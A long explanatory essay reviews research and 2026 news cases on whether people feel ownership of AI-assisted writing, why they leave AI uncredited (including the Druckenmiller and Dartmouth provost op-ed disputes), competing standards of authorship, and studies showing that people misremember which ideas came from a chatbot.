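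It is less clear whether people can feel strong ownership of heavily AI-shaped text. The best support comes from the everyday-tasks survey, but its most striking examples are illustrations rather than text, and the people who made them had supplied the story. The long-prompt stories only partly test this, because the AI wrote the final text but the writer had often supplied much of the plot, and ownership was still only moderate. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, AI suggestions made up roughly 30% of the AI-assisted texts, so most of the words were still the writer's.

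The results for three-word prompts, the finished postcards, and the essays that people wrote with ChatGPT at MIT suggest the opposite. None of these experiments found that people typically feel strong ownership of a text when an AI supplied most of both its content and its wording. Some people may well feel it, particularly if they wanted the result badly or spent a long time getting it right.

### Does the feeling match the contribution?

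A person can contribute ideas, words or decisions to a text. No study here measured all three, but some recorded enough to check whether people's sense of authorship roughly matched what they had contributed.

In the first story experiment, people who wrote longer prompts supplied more of the story, and most of their prompts included plot details. Joshi and Vogel used a model to score how similar each prompt was in meaning to the finished story, where 1 would mean identical texts. The average score rose from .27 for the shortest prompts to .43 and then .59 for the longest, and similarity had a correlation of .75 with ownership. In the second experiment, where every prompt had at least 150 words, similarity and ownership were no longer strongly related. People seem to feel more ownership when they supply a plot than when they supply three nouns, but smaller differences in what they supply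 seem to affect the feeling much less.

Edits followed a similar pattern in the experiment by Dhillon and colleagues. People made about 14% fewer edits with sentence suggestions than when writing unaided, and about a third fewer with paragraph suggestions, where ownership was lowest. An edit count is a crude measure, though, because a corrected typo counts as much as a new argument.

A longer prompt does not always contain more of the story. One participant asked for simple words that children could understand and repeated the required length, but suggested no events. Such instructions may affect the style, but they leave the plot to the AI. In the follow-up, moving the slider contributed nothing to the story, yet one participant felt "a slightly deeper connection" to it because of the work involved. Since the prompts also grew longer, it isn't possible to say how much of the average increase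 in ownership came from effort that added nothing to the story.

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest case of people feeling more ownership of a text while writing a smaller share of it. Their text editor recorded how much of each final text came from accepted suggestions. Matching the suggestions to the writer's style raised that share by about 5 percentage points on average across the three tasks, or about 7 points across the two tasks with AI help (the email task had no suggestions). Writers who received these personalised suggestions also felt, on average, that the texts were more their own.

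They are not necessarily mistaken. A writer who chooses a sentence because it sounds right has made a decision about the text, and psychological ownership is not meant to measure how many words someone wrote. A stronger feeling of ownership is therefore not reliable evidence that the writer contributed more. For example, one participant's writing sample was a story about the joy of gardening, and in a cover letter the AI compared their software tool to "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes." The AI came up with this comparison, even though it may have suited the participant's style.

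The word count also misses some of what the AI contributed. If a writer rejects a suggestion after reading it and then types the same idea in other words, the editor counts those words as the writer's. Zhang and colleagues also analysed ownership and the AI's share separately, so their results show how the averages changed, but not whether the writers who accepted the most AI text felt the most ownership.

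Carson and colleagues did compare the two within one group, but they used people's own estimates of the AI's role. In the second study, participants rated how central AI had been to the work, from 1 (little or no role) to 7 (created almost entirely by AI). People who rated it as more central felt slightly less authentic. The correlation was only −.13, so the ratings accounted for less than 2% of the variation in authenticity. Carson and colleagues take this as a sign that any degree of AI use weakens the feeling. Another possibility is that people cannot judge very accurately how central the AI was, especially for a work they made some time ago.

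Wei and colleagues' survey of everyday tasks has the same difficulty, because respondents reported both how much they had contributed and how much the work felt like their own. People who said they had led the work also said it felt like theirs, but saying "I led it" may partly be another way of expressing ownership. To find out whether they had led it, researchers would need to see the prompts, the AI's replies and each person's changes.

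## Why do people leave the AI uncredited, and is that a false claim?

Many participants in the postcard experiments left the AI off the byline even though they knew it had supplied their cards. Two public disputes in 2026 each involved a prominent man who had used AI to write an opinion column and published it under his name alone. Both men said that the ideas were their own.

### An investor and a provost

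On 24 August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published a column in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for intervening in the bond market. Social media users soon posted results from Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text is AI-written, which suggested that AI had written the column. Asked about it the next day, Druckenmiller said "of course I used AI", according to Stein (2026) in *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He said he now wrote everything that way, for the same reason he used a calculator for maths problems. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, adds that he denied AI had written "the whole thing" and stressed that he had rejected many of its suggestions. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message."

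The *Journal* defended Druckenmiller. Its editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, said the question was whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. Nover (2026) reports in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the paper did not tell readers about the AI when it published the column or after Druckenmiller confirmed using it. The *Journal*'s news reporters work under different rules, and LoGiurato (2026) found in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some of them and their union were worried about the precedent.

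Other newspapers are stricter. The journalism site Nieman Lab contacted 24 US papers, and none of the editors who replied would accept an AI-written opinion piece (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). Since May 2026, *The New York Times* has forbidden contributors to use generative AI even to "clean up" or "rephrase" their writing.

Santiago Schnell was the provost of Dartmouth College, its most senior academic officer after the president. On 9 August, *The Washington Post* published his column on AI cheating, which argued that a degree should distinguish what students can do alone from what they can do with AI. Later that month, the news site Semafor ran the column through the AI detector Pangram, which scored it 100% AI-written. ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing*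 (2026) reports that Schnell said he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" but that the column came from his "own thinking". The student newspaper, The Dartmouth, then tested the other articles and columns he had published in 2026. Its article *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) gives a median score of 96%. Schnell told the paper that he developed the arguments, did the research, prepared the drafts and decided what went into the final text.

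Dartmouth's president asked an independent committee to investigate. Its report, Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), identifies two pieces in which Schnell broke the publisher's rules on AI: the *Post* column and a paper in the journal *ChemSystemsChem*, of which he was the only author. The committee decided not to use Pangram. Its evidence on the paper came from logs of Schnell's conversations with the chatbot Claude on a Dartmouth account. He had asked Claude to write a mock referee report, correct the paper's files directly, revise a figure, and look for scientific problems.

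Schnell told the president that he had relied on older instructions to authors, and that his use of AI did not amount to the substantive editing that the newer ones required authors to disclose. He added that disclosing it would still have been best. The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. In October Schnell wrote to the journal that he had used ChatGPT for language, code and consistency checks, but he did not mention Claude.

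The committee looked at only some of the 30 or more pieces that Schnell had published since joining Dartmouth, and chose those in which it could most easily establish a breach, so we can infer little from two breaches about how often he broke such rules. The committee also lacked the logs of his personal AI accounts, which he did not hand over. It concluded that he had used AI to "meaningfully alter his writing" and "was not forthcoming" about it. Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) announced on 28 October that he had resigned and was leaving the university.

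We don't know which of the two men relied on AI more, but the difference in outcome doesn't depend on that. The *Journal*'s opinion page permitted what Druckenmiller did, and he admitted it when asked. Schnell broke the rules of two publications and, in the committee's judgement, was not candid afterwards. He also helped lead a college where students and faculty saw a double standard in how it applied its AI rules, according to *Dartmouth Provost’s “AI Dependency” Sparks Backlash* (Palmer, 2026).

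### What a detector score can show

A high Pangram score is evidence that an AI wrote a text, but not proof. The Dartmouth cites a University of Chicago audit that found a "near-zero error rate". *AI writing already appearing on NYT, WSJ, WASHPOST opinion pages* (Mark, 2026) reports that Pangram rated ten of 310 guest columns, drawn from one month in three newspapers, at least 80% AI. If the program wrongly flags one in every 1,000 human-written columns, we would expect about 0.3 false alarms among 310 columns. Most or all of the ten flags would then be correct, though any one of them could still be a false alarm.

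The psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert says he is such an exception. In November 2026 *The New York Times* published an essay of his that Pangram rated more than 70% AI. He denies using AI to write it, and acknowledges only that he has occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, found that Alpert's columns from the 2010s score as entirely human. That counts against him, though he replies that his style has changed over the years. The scores are nearly all the evidence in his case, whereas Druckenmiller admitted using AI, and Schnell made admissions and left logs.

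Even an accurate detector score measures only wording. When Schnell emailed a statement to The Dartmouth, the newspaper ran it through a detector too and found that it was AI-written. He answered that he had written a draft and then used AI to help with the language. The finding and his account can both be true, because a model that rewrites a draft may replace nearly every sentence. The score would be much the same if he had typed a one-line request and sent the result.

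The same problem affects Pangram's estimate that AI generated 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Authors don't learn who reviewed their papers, so reviewers aren't claiming public credit for the prose. Authors need to know whether a qualified person read the paper and formed a view of it. The 21% could include reviews that a model wrote from the reviewer's own detailed notes, as well as reviews from people who uploaded the paper and never read it.

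### Four reasons for leaving the AI out

Druckenmiller's comparison with a calculator reflects a common argument that the AI is a tool and people don't credit tools. This is convincing when the AI only carries out what the writer has decided. But he also said that he had rejected many of its suggestions, and a calculator doesn't make suggestions. One line in his column is that a high yield on 30-year bonds "isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." Readers can't tell from his byline whether he or the AI wrote it.

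People don't seem to treat all AI help as the use of a tool. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), whose work *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) draws on, found that people assign credit according to the type and amount of the AI's contribution and who took the initiative. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, likewise concludes from earlier research that people don't judge contributions by the amount of activity alone. A writer who thinks this way might credit a model for a new argument but not for moving a lot of commas.

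A second reason is that there may be nowhere to put the credit. Draxler and colleagues note that scientific publishers, including *Nature*, have discouraged or banned listing a text generator as an author, and recommend describing its use in the methods section. The OpenAI terms that required customers to disclose GPT-3's text also required them to publish it under their own name or their company's. Someone who followed these rules would leave the AI off the byline but still disclose its use. Participants also credited the AI far more often when they had a menu of possible authors than when they had a blank field.

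Writers may also stay silent because disclosing AI use can make people trust them less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. More than 5,000 people took part, and they tended to have less trust in people who disclosed using AI, according to University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory didn't prevent the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, which suggests that doubts about the quality of the work are only part of the explanation. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that disclosure reduces legitimacy, the sense that somebody is doing their job properly. Readers may also trust the text itself less. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes earlier experiments in which people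 believed news less when it came from generative AI.

Getting caught costs more trust than owning up. The abstract of Schilke and Reimann's article reports that the loss was larger when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. We can write the choice as a simple comparison. Let d be the trust lost by disclosing, e the trust lost by being exposed, and p the chance of exposure. Silence costs less trust on average when

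p × e < d, or p < d / e

If being exposed lost a writer twice as much trust as disclosing AI use, staying silent would lose less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below one half. (The "twice" is only for illustration.) Someone who cares only about being trusted, and doesn't expect anyone to check, therefore has a reason to say nothing. Better detectors weaken that reason. The trust penalty may also shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, though the University of Arizona says it is unclear whether it will.

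These experiments measured how people react when writers disclose AI use. Those reactions give writers a reason to keep quiet, but the experiments don't show that writers keep quiet for that reason. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, some respondents said they would be ashamed to admit using AI. Others said it depended on the audience, and some would tell colleagues but not clients.

A fourth reason is that several respondents feared losing credit for their own part. One worried people would think "that I didn't do any work". These respondents generally preferred describing what the AI had done to labelling the result. That preference is reasonable, because "AI-generated" would be a misleading label for an essay whose argument the writer had worked out over a week and a model had then polished. But one respondent would disclose the AI's help because otherwise "I'd be taking way more credit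 than I deserve". The survey had a small sample of mostly heavy AI users, so it shows that people have these reasons but not how common they are.

In the postcard experiments, the lack of an obvious place to name the AI is a more likely reason for leaving it uncredited than fear of losing trust. The habit of treating software as a tool may also have contributed. Fear of losing trust probably doesn't explain much, because the cards had no real recipient.

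### Three standards of authorship

Whether a byline that omits the AI is false depends on what a byline means. People judge this by at least three standards, often without saying which.

Under the *wording standard*, the author is whoever produced the words. The Danish culture minister, Zenia Stampe, applied this standard on television when she concluded that the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg, who had used AI while writing his autobiography, had not written the book himself. By this standard, Druckenmiller and Schnell were at most part-authors of their columns, and their share depends on how much of their own wording survived. Schnell's chemistry paper is also partly Claude's, since the committee found that he had used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially.

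The best objection is that we don't apply this standard to anyone else. Editors rewrite columns without joining the byline, and voters hold a politician to the promises in a speech even if a speechwriter drafted every line. A defender can reply that readers sometimes care about the wording itself. A teacher reads a student's essay partly to find out whether the student can write, and people buy a memoir partly for the voice. A change of wording can also change the meaning, as it did in the email about a March start. The reply is convincing for essays and memoirs, but much less so for a famous investor's column about bond yields, because most readers want to know what the investor thinks.

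Under the *contribution standard*, anyone who contributed substantially is an author. The medical journal editors' rule is one version, and it requires an author to meet every condition, from drafting or "critically revising" the work to taking responsibility for it. If Druckenmiller's account is right, he meets them all. Schnell very probably does too for his chemistry paper. The committee objects that he did not disclose the AI, but never suggests that someone else should have been the paper's author. A language model can't be an author under this rule, however much of the text it wrote, because it can't take responsibility for the paper.

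This standard seems to allow ghostwriting, which journals adopted authorship criteria partly to stop. A researcher could have a model draft a whole paper, then make some changes, approve the result and qualify as the only author, because "critically revising" could mean a careful reworking or a quick read with a few corrections. The reply is that the criteria decide only who is named as an author, and that separate rules cover help that falls short of authorship. On this view, Schnell's paper can name the right author and still omit something its readers should have been told. I think this reply mostly succeeds, but it leaves "critically revising" vague. It also relies on writers to report their own use of AI accurately, and investigators rarely get to read the logs.

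Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, defends an *answerability standard*, under which the author is the person who can answer for the text. Bjerre takes this from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who saw the author's name as a way of attributing texts to someone and argued that this practice has changed over time. On this view, authorship depends on whether the writer can still understand, evaluate and redirect the work and answer for the result, not on how much of the work took place in the writer's head.

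Bjerre's main evidence is from medicine. In a study of 70 clinicians, average diagnostic performance was 75% with conventional resources, 82% when an AI gave a second opinion, and 85% when the AI answered first and the clinician assessed its answer. This supports Bjerre's claim that outside help can improve a person's judgement. It is weaker support for Bjerre's standard, because a clinician can accept a correct diagnosis without being able to explain it.

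Druckenmiller passes this test if he can defend his argument about the bond market, as he probably can after a career in finance. Gigot's test for the *Journal* is stricter because it also requires the argument to have been the author's originally. Schnell could presumably defend what his column says about degrees, but the committee doubted his answers about how he had written it.

One objection to the answerability standard is that it is too easy to meet. A student could buy an essay, study it until they could defend every line, and become its author. A defender could reply that answering for a text includes answering truthfully when asked where it came from, so the student would have to admit the purchase or lie. This reply resolves the student's case, but it makes the standard more demanding than it first seems. A writer who is evasive about using AI then answers for the text only in part,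 which would count against Schnell and in favour of Druckenmiller.

So the same name on the same column can be correct under the answerability standard and wrong under the wording standard, and calling it a "misattribution" is incomplete without saying which standard is in use. Better records wouldn't remove the disagreement. *When No One Owns the Judgment* makes a similar point about logs of people's work with AI, which can show where a model influenced a text but not whether that influence should reduce the person's credit. Whether it should depends on what people in the setting owe one another.

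A publisher can set a rule that decides whether leaving the AI uncredited is a false claim in its own pages. A contributor who signs an essay in *The New York Times* now implicitly tells its editors that no generative AI helped with the writing. If one did, the contributor has misled them under any theory of authorship. The *Journal*'s opinion page has no such rule, so Druckenmiller's byline was not false by the paper's own standard. Some of his readers may have assumed that he wrote every sentence, and a one-line note would have corrected them.

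### "The ideas were mine"

Both men also made a claim about where their ideas came from, and the truth of that claim doesn't depend on a standard of authorship. Suppose a columnist asks a model for arguments against a new tax, gets five, and builds a column on the third. The columnist types every word, checks the facts and can defend the argument in a debate, and so is the author by all three standards. But if an editor asks where the argument came from and the columnist says, "I thought of it myself", that is false under any of the standards, because the argument came from the model.

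In practice, an idea often comes from both the writer and the AI. A writer may have a vague worry about a tax, which a model turns into a definite argument and the writer then narrows. Neither "my idea" nor "the AI's idea" describes this well, because both contributed, and choosing a different standard of authorship wouldn't change that. The writer could still describe it accurately by saying who added what.

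Nobody has shown that Druckenmiller or Schnell was wrong to say the ideas were his own. Pangram can't test the claim, since it analyses only the finished text. The logs of Schnell's conversations are better evidence, but the requests quoted in the committee's report are mostly about revising and checking a paper he had already written. Still, a writer could say in good faith that all the ideas were their own and be wrong about some of them. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Kim and colleagues traced the influence of people and AI across the turns of a conversation and found that the AI may have little effect on the overall direction but more on detailed requirements and small decisions, which users don't always recognise.

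## Do people remember which ideas and sentences came from the AI?

After a week, people can usually tell whether they or an AI wrote a sentence, but they are much worse at remembering who came up with the idea in it. They do worst when the AI supplies an idea and they put it into their own words. In that situation, participants in a study by Zindulka and colleagues usually said the idea had been their own.

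### How people work out where an idea came from

People use a memory's features to infer where it came from, because memories aren't labeled with their source. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain this process, called source monitoring, in their article *Source Monitoring*.

Suppose a librarian rereads a plan she wrote last month with a chatbot's help and finds a proposal to lend out power tools. Rereading it brings back a few details from when she was writing, such as what was on her screen and what she was thinking. She compares them with what she would expect to remember about an idea of her own and about one she had read. If she remembers weighing power tools against sewing machines, she will probably decide that the idea was hers, because memories of our own thoughts tend to include more of this mental effort. If she remembers a list appearing in a chat window,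 she will probably credit the chatbot, because memories of things we have seen usually include more visual detail.

People mostly make these judgements quickly, with little thought. They can also check more carefully, for example by remembering that they didn't open the chatbot until the plan was finished, and they are more likely to do so when a mistake would be serious. They make more errors when the possible sources are similar, or when they were paying attention to something else at the time. Writing with a chatbot seems likely to cause such errors, because its suggestions are about the same topic as the writer's own thoughts and often end up in the same document.

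Zindulka and colleagues suggest that ease may be another clue, and that people mistake text they can process easily for text they wrote themselves. This would make a chatbot's smooth prose especially easy to claim. The study they cite, Huang and Shanks's *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (2021), doesn't show this. Huang and Shanks presented words in different sizes and positions, then timed how quickly people could identify each word as it gradually became clear on a screen. People were faster on the words whose source they remembered correctly. Nobody in the experiment wrote anything, so it tells us little about whether people claim an AI's sentences because those sentences are easy to read.

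People also remember things better if they produced them than if they only read them. Slamecka and Graf first described this generation effect in 1978, after five experiments with words, according to *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* reports that a later analysis of 86 studies found a benefit of about 0.4 standard deviations. The benefit grows over time, but *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning* reports that harder tasks don't increase it.

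AI can take away some of this advantage. *ChatGPT acts as a "cognitive crutch" that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which students who used AI to study new material tended to remember less of it weeks later. This is a loss of content, like the poor recall of essays in the MIT experiment, rather than a mistake about where the content came from.

### Claiming other people's ideas

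Long before chatbots, psychologists were studying unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, in which people present someone else's idea as their own without realising it. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of the research, describes source monitoring as the most plausible explanation.

In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had students in groups of four take turns naming examples of categories such as sports and musical instruments. According to SMU, Brown's university, each student gave four examples per category and then tried to write down their own four. 75% of the students listed at least one item that somebody else had said. When they then tried to think of new examples, 70% repeated an old one, nearly always another student's. These last figures come from the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian (2014).

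Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a much lower rate for the same research, between 3% and 9%. The figures are compatible because one counts people and the other counts answers. With four categories, each student had 16 items to recall. If each answer had an 8% chance of being someone else's item, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making at least one would be:

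1 − (1 − .08)^16 = .74

So about three-quarters of the students could make at least one mistake even if only one answer in 12 was wrong. Some of the wrong answers may also have been guesses, because Brown and Murphy required four answers per category. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) note in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* that people may comply with such a rule by writing down items they know aren't theirs.

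Hollins and colleagues let people stop when they ran out of answers, and also measured how often people credited their own answers to a partner. In one experiment, pairs took turns naming items in categories such as fruits, sports and furniture. They later wrote down everything they could recall in two columns, one for their own answers and one for their partner's. After a day, the 19 people who finished the experiment claimed 9.4% of their partner's items and gave away 6.3% of their own. After a week, the figures were 22.1% and 17.2%. The difference between claiming and giving away was not statistically significant, so the errors don't look like a simple tendency to take credit.

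In another experiment, reported in *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had, but the task was also different, so the computer may not have caused the difference.

The closest comparison with using an AI's idea is *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012). Students in groups of four thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student then wrote three ways to improve some of the group's ideas, rated how easily they could imagine others, and did nothing more with the rest. A week later, the students tried to recall the ideas they had come up with themselves, and were told not to guess.

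The students had improved 24 ideas from other people, imagined 12 and left 12 alone. On average, they later claimed as their own 0.26 of the 12 ideas they had left alone, 0.50 of the 12 they had imagined, and about 1.36 out of every 12 they had improved. In a second experiment, with ideas about student life, the corresponding averages were 0.62, 0.66 and 1.59. Perfect and Stark say in their abstract that improving an idea doubled the rate of plagiarism, but students plagiarized improved ideas about five times as often as ideas they had left alone in the first experiment, and about two and a half times as often in the second.

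Students were as likely to claim an idea they had improved for an older person's use as one they had improved for their own, so they probably weren't claiming ideas because they had tailored them to their own lives. In earlier work by the same researchers, imagining an idea that someone else had already improved didn't lead people to claim it either. Perfect and Stark therefore think that improving an idea takes similar work to coming up with one, and that people later confuse the two. Improving an idea still made people more likely to claim it when they were paid to avoid plagiarism.

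### Forty ideas and a surprise test

Zindulka and colleagues gave 184 adults in the US and the UK eight problems to solve, such as how to stay cool in summer or help older people remember their medicine. About three-quarters of the participants used AI tools at least several times a week. Each person entered five ideas per problem, using a few keywords for each idea. They thought of the ideas themselves for half of the problems and took them from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for the other half. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, using the chatbot for half of them.

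This gave four combinations, with about ten ideas in each: the participant did both steps alone, used the chatbot for both, used it only for the first, or used it only for the second. The memory test came about six days later. When it began, only 18 people correctly guessed that it would be about their earlier ideas or solutions, so few could have prepared for it.

Participants judged sources only for the sentences they said they recognised. They saw the original problem and the finished sentence, but not the keywords. The table gives the results for the source of the idea, as percentages that a statistical model estimated for a typical participant.

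| Idea from | Sentence from | Correct about the idea's source | Said the idea came with AI support | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 7.6% | 85.2 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 36.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.9 |

When participants had written a sentence about the AI's idea, they correctly identified its source less than half the time. Forgetting alone wouldn't explain this, since people guessing at random would be right half the time. The most likely cause is writing the sentence. Explaining in your own words how an idea would work is much like improving it, and people could easily mistake the memory of that effort for a memory of thinking up the idea.

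The figures for mixed work, where either the participant or the AI supplied the idea and the other wrote the sentence, support this. Participants credited the AI with 37.7% of the ideas it had supplied and they had written up, and with 36.0% of the ideas they had thought of and it had written up, so they barely distinguished the two cases. They did remember something about where the ideas came from, because when they had written the sentence themselves, they credited the AI with 37.7% of its ideas and only 7.6% of their own. But who had written the sentence influenced their answers about as much as who had supplied the idea, and in mixed work these influences worked in opposite directions and almost cancelled out.

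Zindulka and colleagues conclude that consistent work helps memory, and recommend that people who have to rely on their memory do both steps alone or both with AI. I don't think this follows. Someone who remembered nothing about the ideas, and gave the same answer for the idea as for the sentence, would also do well in consistent work and badly in mixed work. This shortcut, rather than better memory, could partly explain the higher score for using AI at both steps.

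People remembered the source of sentences much better. They were right 91.5% of the time when they had worked alone and 89.2% when they had used AI for both the idea and the sentence. When the AI had supplied only one of the two, they were right about 79% of the time if it was the idea and 80% if it was the sentence.

Participants also found it harder to recognise work they had done with the AI, as the generation effect would suggest. They recognised about 98% of the sentences when they had done everything themselves, compared with 88% when they had used the AI for both the idea and the wording.

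### What "95% lower odds" means

Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence. This sounds as though almost nobody got it right, but odds aren't the same as percentages. The odds are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

no AI: 92.4 / 7.6 = 12.2

AI idea, own sentence: 37.7 / 62.3 = 0.61

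0.61 / 12.2 = 0.05

The odds of a correct answer fell by 95%. The share of correct answers fell by 55 percentage points, or about 59% of its original value, which is still a very large effect.

The difference between odds and percentages matters even more for the smaller effects. Participants' odds of correctly naming who wrote a sentence were 65% lower when the idea came from the AI and they wrote the sentence themselves, but the share of correct answers fell only from 91.5% to 79.0%.

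### Confident about the wrong ideas

Participants had little sense of when their memory was failing. Their accuracy in identifying an idea's source was 55 points lower when they had written about the AI's ideas than when they had worked alone, but their average confidence fell only from 85 to 80 out of 100.

For ideas they had both thought of and written up, people were about 11 points surer on the confidence slider when they were right than when they were wrong. For AI ideas they had written up themselves, the difference was less than one point and not statistically significant. A separate correlation between confidence and accuracy for those ideas was slightly negative (−.09), so people were, if anything, a little surer when they were wrong. The correlation was about zero when the idea was their own and the AI wrote the sentence. These comparisons are more useful than the ratings alone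 because the slider ran from "Very unsure" to "Very sure", so a rating of 80 doesn't necessarily mean that someone expected to be right 80% of the time.

People's confidence matched their accuracy more closely for sentences than for ideas. In all four combinations, they were 5.5 to 11 points more confident when they had correctly named who wrote the sentence than when they had not.

At the end of the test, participants on average overestimated how many answers they had got right, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These are relative figures, so somebody who got half of the ideas right would typically have guessed 56%. This overconfidence is fairly mild, and the bigger problem for a writer is that feeling sure about a particular idea gives almost no indication of whether it came from the AI.

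### A model of remembering and guessing

Someone can name the right source because they remember it or because they guess correctly. To separate memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, which works like a flow chart of the mental steps that might lead to an answer, with a probability at each fork.

First, the person either recognises the sentence or doesn't, and the model puts the chance of recognition at .86. If they recognise it, they may also remember where the idea came from, with a probability of .39. If they don't remember, they guess, and say "AI" with a probability of .43. To claim an AI idea as their own, a person who recognises the sentence has to forget the idea's source and then guess "me":

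(1 − .39) × (1 − .43) = .61 × .57 = .35

According to the model, then, among the sentences they recognise, people claim about 35% of the AI's ideas as their own. The chance of the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with their own idea, is about 26% (.61 × .43). For sentences, the estimated probability is .62 that people remember the source and .60 that they guess "AI" when they don't. This gives a 15% chance of claiming an AI sentence and a 23% chance of crediting the AI with their own. People who have forgotten the source thus tend to assume that an idea was theirs and that a polished sentence was the AI's.

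The 35% is an average over two very different situations. Participants claimed about 62% of the AI's ideas as their own when they had written the sentence themselves, but only about 21% when the AI had written it. The average therefore considerably underestimates the errors people make when they write up an AI's idea themselves.

Assuming that memory is worse in mixed work doesn't fix the model. Even if people remembered no sources, guessing "AI" 43% of the time would make them right about 43% of the AI's ideas, but they got only 37.7% right. Their guesses probably depend on who wrote the sentence, which the model doesn't allow for. Zindulka and colleagues first tried to model the two answers together, but that version couldn't reproduce how closely the answers were linked, so they used a separate tree for each. They describe the estimates as summaries of average behaviour.

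### Did people forget, or judge the idea differently?

Some of the errors may reflect the difficulty of the question rather than faulty memory. Participants had to say whether they had come up with the "underlying idea for the solution" on their own or with AI support, which can be hard to judge for mixed work. In one example, the AI supplied the keywords "Resilient Infrastructure" for a problem about extreme weather. The participant then wrote about tough buildings, roads and utilities that could withstand floods, storms and heatwaves, lower the cost of damage and speed up recovery. The participant had supplied nearly all of the detail and might reasonably have felt that the underlying idea was theirs, but the experiment would count that answer as wrong.

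The ideas were also short, with a median length of three words, and many were ordinary. One of the AI's was "Promote eco-friendly materials", which plenty of people would have thought of before. A columnist who takes an unusual argument from a chatbot has much more to remember, perhaps including their surprise at reading it. So the 62% is not a good estimate of how often columnists would claim an AI's argument as their own.

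With the chatbot on, participants could paste its text into the form and delete parts of it, but they could not type, so they couldn't edit the text as they would in ordinary writing. This restriction gave the researchers a clear record. It may have helped participants' memory, since pasting feels different from typing, but it could also have made their memory worse, since pasting takes little thought. People who partly rewrite an AI's sentence may have fewer clues to its origin, but the experiment didn't test this.

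Participants could also look for clues in the sentences instead of relying on memory. About 58% said that features such as tone, grammar or British spelling could help them decide. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people in other studies identify AI text only 50% to 55% of the time, well below the 80% to 90% accuracy for sentences here. This is only partly convincing, because the participants were comparing the AI's style with their own, which they know better than a stranger's. Most of them were also frequent AI users, and Zindulka and colleagues cite evidence that such people are better at spotting AI text.

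Style could also help explain the errors about ideas. Participants saw only the finished sentence, so if it sounded like a chatbot, they might have credited the AI with the idea too. Showing them the original keywords might have reduced these errors, and it would have made clear which idea the question was about.

Participants may sometimes have relied on a sentence's topic more than on any particular memory. Some of the unseen sentences in the test were about problems they had worked on, but each included an invented or unfamiliar name to make it easy to reject, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" for cleaning the oceans. Participants still said they had worked on 39% of these sentences, compared with 18% of unseen sentences about unfamiliar problems. Some participants may have been answering carelessly after dozens of similar questions.

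These objections make the exact rates uncertain but don't overturn the main finding. People would have to interpret the question very generously to count most of the AI's ideas as their own. The experiments on improving other people's ideas also found the same kind of mistake without any AI. They can't confirm the size of the effect, because people had to recall the ideas without seeing them and may have left out the ones they remembered poorly.

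### Giving credit away

People also sometimes credit the AI with their own ideas. When the AI had written the sentence, participants said that 36% of their own ideas had come with AI support. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka warns that people who make this mistake may underestimate their own abilities. He also considers it unrealistic to expect students to disclose the details of their AI use from memory, and recommends documenting the work as it happens. A student relying on memory could report AI help they never received and also omit some of the help they got.

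Forgetting doesn't explain the AI ghostwriter effect, because participants in the postcard experiments knew which cards the AI had supplied. But misremembering where ideas came from could lead writers to credit the AI even less, since even those who want to acknowledge every AI idea can only acknowledge the ones they remember came from the AI.

### Do readers notice that a source is an AI?

People may not pay much attention to whether information comes from an AI. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, asked 101 German speakers to imagine that they were preparing for a pub quiz. The participants read 84 trivia statements, each on a simplified screenshot of one of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. In an unannounced test, they then saw these statements mixed with 42 new ones and were asked which website each had come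 from.

Someone who had forgotten the website but remembered that it was an AI might confuse ChatGPT with Gemini, but wouldn't choose an encyclopedia written by people. Metzger and colleagues used these errors in another processing tree to estimate how often people who had forgotten the website still remembered the type of source. The estimate was zero for AI sites and .12 for human ones, although participants could tell old statements from new ones quite well.

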